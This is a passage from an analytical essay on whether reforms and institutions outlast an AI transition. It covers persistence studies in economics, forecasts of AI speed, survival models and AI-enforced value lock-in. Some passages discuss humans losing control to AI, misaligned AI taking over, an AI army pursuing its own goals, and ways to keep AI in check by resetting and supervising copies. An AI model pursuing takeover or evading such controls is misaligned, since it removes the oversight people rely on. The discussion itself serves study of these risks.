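*The Standard Errors of Persistence*, whose final version came out in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025, re-tested one leading result from each of 30 persistence studies. Its new method adds flexible geographical trends to the statistical model, then estimates uncertainty by dividing the map into a few large blocks, usually four, instead of treating each place as a separate piece of evidence. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level.

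The results from Peru and the former colonies were among those that failed. The table gives p-values, where a p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if there were really none:

| Result re-tested | Original method | With simple trends | Full new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Towns in 1500 and income today | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
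| Settler deaths and property rights | below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Conley and Kelly emphasise that they have not disproved anything. A high p-value may only mean that the data are too poor to measure a real effect. Their method is also strict. With four blocks, a result that would ordinarily just pass the 5% test gets a p-value of 0.14. And if good institutions clustered in certain parts of the world, controlling for geographical trends may remove part of their effect along with the noise.

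The re-test affects the two main studies differently. For the mita, it checked the effect on household consumption, which was already uncertain in Dell's most flexible model. It did not check the effects on children's heights or haciendas, for which the evidence is stronger. Dell's conclusion that the mita did lasting harm still seems more likely than not, though the 25% figure could easily be wrong.

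The re-test of *Reversal of Fortune* used the 40 countries with data on towns, not the larger set with data on population density, and did not examine when the reversal happened. The United States is clearly richer than Peru now, but it is unproven that institutions were the reason, so the claim that industrialisation made old institutions matter more is also unproven. That claim is plausible and important for Aird's question, but the evidence is not strong enough to count on a similar increase in the importance of old institutions during the next transition.

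### Why there is no survival rate

Even if all 30 results were sound, they would not show how often the effects of old institutions last. Economists usually start with a difference they can see today, or with an event so large that it probably left a lasting difference. Journals are also more likely to publish a paper that finds an effect.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 old institutions left effects that we could still measure. Researchers study 100 institutions that look promising, including 40 of those 50, and correctly detect 32 effects. The other 60 left no effect. Conley and Kelly found that the methods of a typical persistence study produce a link with pure noise 27% of the time, which would add about 16 false discoveries. If journals publish only the positive results, readers will see 48 studies that find persistence, even though only 5% of the old institutions had lasting effects.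 Readers could see the same 48 positive results if the true rate were 50%.

Some economists publish evidence of effects that didn't last, such as the studies Thorstad cites of bombed cities that soon recovered. But we can't estimate how often effects last from a handful of these studies either, because researchers chose the cities for how severely they were bombed.

### Who meant any of this to happen?

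The other problem is that hardly anyone intended or foresaw the effects in these studies. Francisco Toledo, the viceroy who organised the mita, wanted to restore silver production to its level in the 1550s. In 1571 he ordered a survey of the mines, which helped him work out how many men they needed. He wasn't considering how the mita would affect Peruvian farmers' access to markets in 2001. The landowners outside the boundary wanted roads for their own estates, and as Dell says, they were not trying to make ordinary people prosperous.

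Officials kept large landowners out of mita districts and protected the land of native communities, partly because they hoped to stop the population from collapsing. If Dell is right, this was one of the main reasons those districts ended up poorer, because large landowners shielded people from a state that exploited them even more. A humane observer in 1600 might have wrongly expected this part of the policy to help, since, apart from the forced labour, it looks kinder than letting the landowners in.

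Few of the other studies among the 30 are about deliberate reforms. Some are about the effects of ploughs, tsetse flies or genetic diversity. Of the two results that passed the new test at the 5% level, one links the activity of the Spanish Inquisition to incomes in Spain today, and the other links modern levels of trust to old folk tales in which tricksters get punished.

Two studies of literacy come closer to what Aird had in mind. One found that literacy was higher in the Protestant parts of nineteenth-century Germany, and the other that it is still higher near former Jesuit missions in parts of South America. Martin Luther wanted ordinary people to read the Bible, and the Jesuits taught in their missions, so both results would be lasting effects of a kind someone wanted. In the re-test, the German result had a p-value of 0.12, which is suggestive, but the South American result had a p-value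 of 0.51, so it is now very weak evidence.

### A fair sample of past reforms

To estimate how often reforms last, researchers would have to choose reforms without knowing what became of them. They could use a list made at the time, such as all the bills that reformers put before the British Parliament between 1750 and 1800. The list would include the bill against bull-baiting that failed in 1800, along with many bills that are now forgotten. Researchers could then compare bills that narrowly passed with similar ones that narrowly failed, which would help to show whether passing a bill made a lasting difference or only brought forward a change that would soon have happened anyway.

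The researchers would next write down what supporters and opponents predicted, using only speeches and pamphlets from before the vote. They would also decide in advance to check at set later dates, perhaps 1850, 1900 and 1950, whether the law was still in force, whether places without it had caught up, and whether it was doing more good than harm. Several judges would need to answer the last question without knowing each other's answers, and they would often disagree.

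The sample would have to be large. If 10% of reforms have lasting effects, a random sample of 200 would give a useful estimate of that rate, between about 6% and 14%. But only about 20 reforms in the sample would have lasting effects. If those effects were good in 12 cases, the true share of lasting effects that are good could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%, so the researchers still could not say whether lasting effects tend to be good or bad. Narrowing that range to plus or minus ten percentage points would take about 92 reforms with lasting effects, and therefore a sample of more than 900. Even this assumes that each reform survives or fails independently. A revolution or an invasion can end dozens at once, so the sample would need to cover several countries.

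No such sample seems to exist, but much of the material needed to build one does, because Parliament kept records of the bills it rejected as well as those it passed.

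## How far does an AI transition resemble the Industrial Revolution?

Even a perfect record of which British bills lasted would describe only one transition. How well it predicts what will last through an AI transition depends on whether the two transitions are similar in the ways that affect survival. An AI transition might be much faster than industrialisation, and far more people have anticipated it. Unlike steam engines, AI might also take decisions away from humans.

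### How fast is AI moving?

The Industrial Revolution is conventionally dated from 1760 to 1830, but most of its economic effects came later. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Crafts's finding that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Wages did not start to keep up with output per worker until after the middle of the nineteenth century.

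AI systems now improve noticeably within months. METR, where Cotra works, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human takes to do them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest measurements on 20 November and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At this rate, it would reach a working year (about fifty weeks) in the summer of 2028, after between five and six more doublings. If it doubled only every seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025, it would get there in early 2030.

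Some forecasters who took these trends seriously still underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best system would manage 24-hour tasks about half the time, and she gave only a one-in-five chance to anything above about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had estimated that a new model could manage tasks of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure, about a 40-hour working week, is near the top of her range, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

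AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own further improvement, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be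 wrong or that progress could run into obstacles.

There is also good evidence for the view that change will be slower. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI systems do worse when success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

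Even very capable AI might take a long time to change society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives arguments on both sides. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, and workers, voters and regulators may resist AI. People who expect rapid change reply that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did, and might solve its own deployment problems. They also point out that electricity produced no measurable gain in productivity for decades, so AI could start slowly and still have an enormous effect later. On current evidence, a transition could plausibly take anything from a few years to several decades.

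### What speed does to an institution

A fast transition gives ordinary politics less time to undo earlier work. Suppose a law has a 1% chance of ending each year for reasons unrelated to technology, such as a change of government. It has about a 50% chance of lasting through a 70-year transition, but a 95% chance of lasting through a five-year one.

The people who care about an institution are also more likely to live through a short transition. Benezet died in 1784, three years before the London committee first met, so the campaign against the slave trade depended on others taking up his ideas. If an AI transition began in 2030 and took five years, most of today's judges, legislators and campaigners would still be alive when it ended, and would not have to rely on successors sharing their views.

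But institutions that survive great changes usually do so because people keep repairing them, and repairs take time. Workers in British towns got the vote in 1867 and used it to end imprisonment for breach of contract in 1875, about a century after the first cotton mills. If a transition created ten problems, each of which would ruin a court system unless legislators dealt with it, and they could deal with one every two years, they would have time for all ten in a 70-year transition but only two in a five-year one.

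A fast transition is hardest on new institutions, because they need time to win support. The ban on slavery north of the Ohio River took decades to win enough local support, and French law had nineteen years to win it in the Rhineland. An organisation founded in 2026 might have only a few years, whereas an old constitution or a popular court already has support. If so, a fast transition favours institutions that are strong when it begins, whether or not they are good.

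Kishtainy points out that governments now have tools for steering technology that they lacked in the early nineteenth century. These tools will help most if the transition is slow enough for governments to use them.

### How much does it help to see it coming?

In 1780 a few people expected machines to make the world richer, but no parliament debated how to prepare for an industrial revolution. Today AI companies, governments and a large part of the public discuss the possible arrival of transformative AI. A reformer can now ask how a law would work if AI systems did most jobs, whereas nobody could ask how the Statute of Artificers would apply to factories when Parliament passed it in 1563.

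People still predict technology much better than its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that his predictions about AI itself were eerily accurate. His predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has accepted. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet likewise foresaw labour-saving machines but wrongly expected Europeans to liberate Africa.

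Experts disagree about whether a transition is coming. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that this disagreement is mainly philosophical, and is about how technology has changed and will change societies rather than about the technology itself. If so, better measurements of AI may not resolve it.

People's expectations of a transition can also change how it happens. *Making AI Inevitable* notes that people who believe AI will transform society feel pressure to develop it first. A race leaves even less time to adapt institutions. No government in 1760 was racing its rivals to industrialise, because none knew that an industrial revolution was coming.

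Foresight helps a reform's opponents as well as its supporters. Gouverneur Morris expected America to fill up with factory workers, and he tried to deny them the vote in advance. Someone who expects AI to make a union, a court or an election inconvenient can likewise start weakening it now.

### Who makes the decisions?

When machines replaced muscle power, people found other work that used their brains. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks what work would be left for people if machines replaced their brains too. Spinning machines put many people out of work, but people still decided court cases and chose ministers.

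People might hand such decisions to AI voluntarily. The same post describes an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, even though he expects change to be gradual. One reader replied that this would not require artificial general intelligence, because executives could use many separate systems, each good at something narrow. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that a dispute broke out in November 2026 over what critics call "Handoverism". The critics doubt that anyone who builds extremely powerful AI can avoid handing power to it, and many accuse Anthropic of planning to do so. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has no plan at all. AI systems might also take control against people's wishes.

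Either would be a much sharper break than anything in the Industrial Revolution. The institutions that lasted through industrialisation had defenders whom the powerful needed. Governments needed bondholders' money, Prussia had to govern the lawyers and merchants of the Rhineland, and British politicians eventually needed workers' votes. The handloom weavers, who had no votes and whose labour was losing its value, could not keep the laws that protected them. If AI does nearly all the work and fighting, most people could end up in the weavers' position. Guadeloupe is an even more worrying precedent, because Napoleon restored slavery there once he thought he no longer needed freed slaves as soldiers.

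If people delegate decisions voluntarily, an institution might also survive in form but lose its effect. English law called for annual parliaments for three centuries while kings ignored it. A legislature that approves whatever its AI advisers recommend would still meet and vote, but reforms to how its members deliberate would no longer make any difference. But delegation could instead make a law more effective. A territorial governor weakened the Northwest Ordinance by deciding that it did not apply to slaves already in the territory. An AI official designed to apply the law as written might have freed them, though much would depend on who designed the official.

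The possibility of losing control reduces the chance of survival, σ, without necessarily making it tiny. If *p* is the chance that humans stay in control, then

σ = *p* × (chance of surviving if they do) + (1 − *p*) × (chance of surviving if they don't)

If the last probability is zero, a 30% risk of losing control lowers σ by 30%. Loss of control would have to be almost certain to make σ negligible in this way.

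### Dickens's argument

Some people think σ would be tiny even if humans avoided a hostile takeover. Michael Dickens, who wants campaigns for animals to succeed, argued in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026) that many campaigners treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like the steam engine. He thinks only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows down, because it reaches a natural limit or people choose to stop it, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. He finds it implausible that factory farming would continue after TAI arrives.

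Dickens's main example is meat grown from animal cells, which some governments have banned. One analysis argued that the farm lobby was behind most of these bans, and that there was no obvious way for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to change the politics. Dickens replied that he sees no mechanism that would keep the politics of 2026 going once AGI exists. He points out that "no change" is also a prediction, though people who expect laws to stay the same often say they are only being cautious. He thinks it unlikely that the first superintelligence will follow a written constitution and become a world government, but more likely than no change. Even if AI became no more capable than a very clever human, he expects nearly everyone to be out of work and the present political order to disappear.

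Dickens conveys the scale of the change by quoting Kokotajlo, who imagines a future with trillions of AI systems thinking at a hundred times human speed. Kokotajlo suggests that living through it would be like living through English history from 1520 to 2020 in only five years. In the first year, the official religion changes several times within a few months, but daily life stays the same. In the fourth, railways and the telegraph appear, slavery ends, you move to a city to work in a factory, and several of your friends die in the First World War. At that speed, the Industrial Revolution from 1760 to 1830 takes about eight months, and the abolition campaign, from the first meeting of the London committee to the Abolition Act, takes five and a half months.

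The comparison conveys well how helpless an ordinary person might feel, but it is weaker evidence that institutions would disappear. England had a parliament and a monarch in both 1520 and 2020. It abolished the monarchy in 1649 and restored it in 1660, a gap that would seem like about forty days to the slow observer. These institutions lasted because generations of people living at normal speed kept rebuilding them while the slow observer watched. In Kokotajlo's future, the AI systems would be the fast ones, so whether a parliament survives depends on whether they, or the humans who direct them, want to maintain it.

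#### Replies

Hazo, a reader of Dickens's post, objected that if AI does what people want, people will still be around and may want much the same things as before. Many people find cultivated meat unnatural, for example, and AI might strengthen that view instead of changing it. Similarly, if most people want to keep elections or jury trials, and AI serves them, their wishes could be the kind of mechanism that Dickens says is missing.

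Another reader, titotal, thinks the future will be less predictable than Dickens suggests, and that Dickens simply assumes AI will quickly deliver every technology anyone has proposed. Someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a future with powerful computers in people's pockets but no human travel beyond the Moon. Chris Leong accepts that the future will be profoundly strange, but says this alone doesn't show that campaigners should change what they do.

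A reader called Hodz accused Dickens of confusing transformative AI (TAI) with artificial general intelligence. Hodz argued that AI might replace every programmer and still be unable to do laboratory work or nursing. Dickens replied that this is almost impossible, because programming and mathematics are the skills needed to improve AI, so an AI that had mastered them would soon lead to one that could do the rest. His reply has become more persuasive since METR's study of Anthropic, but METR's tests of judgment suggest that the remaining skills may be harder to automate than he expects. Hodz is right about the definition, because TAI includes changes no bigger than the Industrial Revolution, while Dickens's argument applies mostly to much larger ones.

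James Öz agreed that the world might become very strange, but thought that present campaigns could probably do little to influence such a world, so most of their effect would come in less strange futures. Dickens accepted that ignoring AI when setting priorities is fairly reasonable because AI is so unpredictable. He was arguing against the narrower belief that AI will revolutionise technology while laws and politics stay as they are.

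Dickens's view implies that an institution of the 2020s has very little chance of surviving in a form that still matters. He does not give a number, although the difference between 10% and 1% matters a great deal in the survival model. We cannot work out which is closer to the truth by listing strange new technologies.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect a far more gradual change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and use "normal" for technologies that have transformed the world without escaping human control. They argue that a technology affects society only after a long series of steps, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change to fit. *Lab vs. Life* explains that progress at the early steps depends on what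 people learn at the later ones, and mentions Waymo's self-driving cars, whose development began about twenty years ago.

On this view, a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight without changing how they work. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, almost a year after ChatGPT's more powerful "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old for such a fast-moving subject, so they are more useful as illustrations of the theory than as evidence about 2026.

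Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can keep control of AI without first giving it the right values, and that this does not seem particularly hard. Many of the limits on what AI can do come from regulations and people's willingness to use it, so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore say that a sudden breakthrough in AI would not be a reason to doubt their view. Rapid changes in how hospitals, courts and companies work would be much stronger evidence against it than METR's measurements are. They admit, however, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts improving itself.

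If they are right, most institutions have a good chance of surviving, and many will slow the transition. Their example of slow reform is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An institution can last without deserving to, as the three-fifths clause did. A slow transition also exposes reforms to decades of ordinary politics, so some would end for reasons unrelated to AI.

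*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that countries will adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, because their institutions affect who may use it and for what. An institution might then survive in one place and disappear in another, as the French abolition of 1794 lasted in Saint-Domingue but not in Guadeloupe.

If AI turns out to be only as important as electricity, it will not count as TAI, and the transition Aird asked about will not have happened. The normal-technology view is therefore relevant to Aird's question only if gradual change eventually adds up to something as large as the Industrial Revolution. That is possible, since the Industrial Revolution itself was gradual.

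### Garfinkel's two possibilities

Garfinkel, who doubted that anyone in 1780 could have steered industrialisation, argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023) that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology like electricity or the computer. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and at different times in different places. If AI eventually replaces human labour in most areas, however, he expects a period of unusually profound change. The closest parallels would then be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

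On Garfinkel's account, an institution might have to survive decades of gradual change and then the replacement of human labour. If it has an 80% chance of surviving the first and then a 10% chance of surviving the second, its overall chance is 8%. Garfinkel also mentions the Neolithic Revolution, which began thousands of years before writing. We therefore have no record of anyone who tried to improve the institutions of a foraging band, and we don't know whether any such improvements survived the change to farming. If that change is a better parallel for AI than the Industrial Revolution, we have almost no direct historical evidence about σ.

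### Combining the views

Someone unsure which view is right can give each possibility a weight. The numbers here are invented, and they assume that TAI does arrive:

| How the transition goes | Weight | Chance an institution survives | Contribution to σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, with humans in control | 25% | 60% | 15 points |
| Rapid upheaval, with humans in control | 45% | 10% | 4.5 points |
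| Humans lose control | 30% | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 19.5% |

About three-quarters of the total comes from the gradual future, although we gave it the lowest probability. This fits Öz's suggestion that present work makes most of its difference in the less strange worlds. If Dickens persuaded us to lower the 10% to 1%, the total would fall only to about 15%. If he also persuaded us to lower the probability of a gradual transition from 25% to 5%, and to move the other 20 points to rapid upheaval, the total would fall below 4%. The total therefore depends more on how likely a gradual transition is than on exactly how destructive a rapid one would be.

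The table shows only whether an institution survives, not how long it lasts afterwards. If AI makes the institutions that survive a rapid upheaval extremely durable, the second row could be worth more than the first.

### Which historical lessons still apply?

The survival of older institutions through the Industrial Revolution is reassuring if AI changes the world gradually and people stay in charge. It provides little evidence about a world where people's labour and consent no longer matter to those in power, because that never happened in Britain or America.

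Other lessons do not depend on how fast AI advances or whether it stays under control. An institution, good or harmful, lasts if those with power after the transition have a reason to keep it. They will be voters, companies and professions much like today's on the normal-technology view, but on Dickens's view they may be AI systems or the few people who direct them. An institution that appeals only to present-day voters would then be unlikely to last.

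Plans that depend on the details of the later world are a gamble on every view. Dickens thinks it is nearly impossible to say which strategies campaigners should follow after artificial general intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no one knows what social effects AI will have over the next three to five years. They disagree about almost everything else, but the failed predictions of Malthus and Condorcet support them both on this point.

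Reforms against practices that would be harmful in any economy, such as imprisonment without trial, also remain easier to judge. We might have to rethink what counts as imprisonment for minds that can be copied or paused, but humans and animals will suffer from confinement and pain for as long as they exist.

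## Would permanent lock-in through AI preserve earlier work or make it irrelevant?

Institutions that survive an AI transition might last far longer than anything that survived the Industrial Revolution. Cotra told Aird that such lock-in was the most compelling reason to expect predictable effects over many centuries. Lock-in could save earlier work from ordinary decay or wipe it out for good, depending on how and when people make an institution permanent.

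### How AI could hold an institution still

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about whether anyone will do this. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument does not require superintelligence. They count an event as lock-in if it greatly reduces the uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, which includes events that set up no institution, such as human extinction.

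People would start by recording the institution's values in far more detail than a written constitution allows. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology has created. With AGI, the founders could store a mind to answer such questions, such as a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time asking them how their principles apply to difficult cases. Digital copies are also easy to protect. Suppose that each copy of some data has an independent 1% chance of corruption each year, and that a computer resets every copy each year to whatever most of them contain. The chance that most copies are corrupted in a given year is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 80 million with nine. If the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

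AI systems would then interpret and enforce the stored values. Today's institutions have to rely on people, who also want money and status. AGI could do all the work an institution needs to survive, including policing, fighting and producing energy. When a new kind of case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the stored mind, brief it and ask for a ruling. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

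All of this requires aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals its designers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant power would face an easier version of the problem, because it would need only human-level systems and could use slow, expensive safeguards while banning competing AI. If people fail to solve even this version and keep building more capable systems, they expect misaligned AI to take over rather than ordinary politics to continue.

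Error correction stops data from decaying, but an AI's goals might still change as it learns about the world. The institution could therefore keep resetting its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. If a job needed a system with long experience, less experienced copies could supervise that system, test it in simulated crises and inspect its internal workings. Many fresh copies, each briefed differently, could make important decisions by majority vote. If certain arguments reliably turned the systems against the founders' principles, the institution could forbid anyone to study those arguments. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress. Such bans could indefinitely preserve values that would be rejected if examined.

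AGI could also remove what usually brings governments down. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Governments also change when leaders die and their successors want other things, but AI systems need not die. Death may matter less than people assume, though. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. New technology can spread new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism, but this will stop if people eventually run out of major inventions. Many rebellions succeed because soldiers or police let them happen, and AI soldiers loyal to the regime would not allow them.

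AGI would affect earlier reforms most by changing who enforces them. The French code in the Rhineland and the bans on slavery lasted where capable people defended them. With AGI, an institution's founders could build AI systems to defend it, and a law could then last even if it suited no one alive.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could manage that. They think a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere, though they cannot rule out every source of drift.

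### Other ways to make values last

Some of the other mechanisms in MacAskill's essay, such as immortality, do not need a world government. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Lock-in could also come from the design of successors. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and moral progress may work in the same way. Once people can choose the values of the AI systems they build, and perhaps of their children, they may pass on the moral opinions of the day, even without a dictator. A dictator who designed his subjects could make them content, so he would not have to spy on them.

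People might also alter their own minds. A religious believer could make her faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to make their disgust at an unpopular view permanent.

MacAskill also considers defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles once gave defenders this advantage, but attackers eventually learned to overcome them. If star systems turn out to be permanently easy to defend, the first settlers could keep them for as long as they liked. They might trade some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, worry less about early advantages, pointing out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. But the American government broke up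 Standard Oil, and nobody could break up the holdings of an owner able to repel every attacker.

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secures its position for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and this chance halves in each later one. Its chance of never losing power is then

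0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%

If the chance instead stayed at 10% in every period, the government would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, and that figure would keep falling towards zero. The survival model assumed that effects end at a constant yearly rate, *k*, after the transition, so nothing in that model lasts for ever. Some effects can last for ever if *k* falls fast enough over time.

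The people who begin this process may not intend anything permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could compress so many wars and shifts of power into a few years that leaders would need more stability to live out their natural lifespans. Once they had built surveillance systems and ways to enforce treaties, they might need few additional resources to extend that stability.

### A third of the variance

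MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and that most of the fall will come from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If V is the value of the future and C is what happens this century, then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C])

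The first term on the right is the uncertainty we should expect to remain in 2100. The second is the part this century's events will settle, which MacAskill estimates is about a third of the total.

If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, the variance of its value is 2,500. To reduce that variance by a third, the events of this century would have to move the probability of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21%. That would be an enormous change, but the outcome would still be far from certain.

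MacAskill does not derive the figure, so it is best treated as an informed guess. It also doesn't measure how much anyone can influence these events. Accidents that nobody could steer might settle that third of the variance, which would give reformers no extra chance to improve the future. The figure also leaves two-thirds of the variance unsettled, so he expects much to remain undecided in 2100.

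### What difference does the date make?

If lock-in comes *with* the transition, there can be no carry-over effect. The value of the later world, W, would depend only on how the transition went, so W(act, T₀) would equal W(no act, T₀). Earlier work could have lasting effects only by changing how the transition went.

Aird's sceptics would be right about carry-over effects in this case, but work outside AI could still matter. If ministers or company directors write a constitution for AI to enforce, they will base it on the moral opinions they already have. A campaign that changed those opinions in the 2020s, or kept a powerful country democratic, could affect everything afterwards even if its members never thought about AI. MacAskill's suggestion about the American founders is an example of this.

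The reform would also need to last only until lock-in. If its effects have a 1% chance of ending each year and lock-in is ten years away, they have about a 90% chance of lasting until then. But a new campaign might have too little time before lock-in to change anyone's mind.

If lock-in comes decades *after* the transition, reforms that survive the transition can still influence it. This would be a carry-over effect, and it is the possibility that Aird complained people overlook. We can add it to the survival model. Let lock-in arrive L years after the transition, and let *f* be the chance that it fixes the reform in place if the reform is still in force. A reform that it fixes lasts a further D years, and one that it does not fix ends there. Then:

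years after transition = e^(−hT) · σ · [(1 − e^(−kL)) / k + e^(−kL) · f · D]

The table uses the first row of the earlier illustration, in which the transition is ten years away and destroys 90% of effects, and the rest end at a rate of 1% a year. It also assumes that *f* is 10% and D is 10,000 years, which are invented numbers too.

| Lock-in after the transition | Chance the reform is in force when it comes | Expected years of effect before lock-in | Expected years after lock-in |
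|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.2% | 0.9 | 82 |
| 50 years | 5.5% | 3.6 | 55 |
| 200 years | 1.2% | 7.8 | 12 |
| Never | – | 9.0 | 0 |

When lock-in comes after 50 years, most of the expected value depends on a chance of about 1 in 200 that the reform lasts until then and is included in what gets locked in. If *f* were zero, lock-in would cut the reform's expected effect after the transition from 9.0 years to 3.6. Lock-in increases the reform's expected duration when *f* times D is more than the hundred years that a surviving reform would otherwise last on average. With D at 10,000 years, *f* only has to be above 1%, though someone who shares Tarsney's suspicion of tiny probabilities may not want to rely on such a small chance.

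The table covers only reforms that become permanent themselves. A reform might also disappear after influencing what people choose to lock in. For example, an independent newspaper could expose a plan to make one party's rule permanent, then close ten years later.

If lock-in never comes, the effects of earlier work fade as they did after industrialisation, and the history of abolition and constitutional reform is the best guide available. They might fade somewhat more slowly this time, because new technology is one of the things that ends old arrangements, and MacAskill expects technological change to slow as people run out of things to invent.

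Nobody knows which case is most likely. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that permanent institutions would be possible immediately after AGI arrives, since the right kind of AI might take longer to develop. They argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. At 1% a year, the chance is 63% within a century. A reform that also has a 1% chance of ending each year would then have about an even chance of lasting until society enters a stable state. Different things could also become permanent at different times. Governments might agree to an unbreakable ban on certain weapons soon after the transition, but leave property in space or the rights of digital minds undecided for another century.

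### Could anyone hold values still?

Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that AI would stabilise values as easily as MacAskill supposed in *What We Owe the Future*. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing it and it stops working well as the systems around it change. Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would store its values separately, where learning could not change them. He thinks one power could rule permanently only if a single AI very quickly became more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical of that scenario.

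Hanson is right that immortality alone is not enough for lock-in. But Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI's values might be mixed up with everything else it knows, so they propose supervising it and resetting it to an earlier state, which no firm can do with its managers. Their proposed majority vote among copies would still remove only random drift. If every copy has the same flaw in its reasoning, a bad argument could mislead them all. The safeguards would also hold back the power that used them, so it could halt research or keep using older AI only if it had no serious rivals.

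Goldstein and Salib also question the assumption of dominance, noting that nobody in history has had the uncontested economic and military supremacy that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. They think the main question is how anyone would acquire it. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent this, and people who have lived under them have little reason to hand permanent power to a single institution. An AI army might also have its own goals, which would bring it into conflict with the leaders it was meant to protect. Goldstein and Salib compare longtermists to Marx, who identified real dangers in industrialisation but did not foresee how democratic governments would respond.

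This makes a deliberate, peaceful lock-in by general agreement look less likely, but it is less convincing about lock-in by force. MacAskill thinks AI could improve so fast that a small lead becomes decisive, so one country might become dominant before its rivals could respond. He also argues that two countries could bind themselves permanently by treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. Goldstein and Salib expect elections and separated powers to prevent lock-in. Even if they are right, older reforms would still matter, because people built these institutions long before AI and they would help part of the world avoid lock-in.

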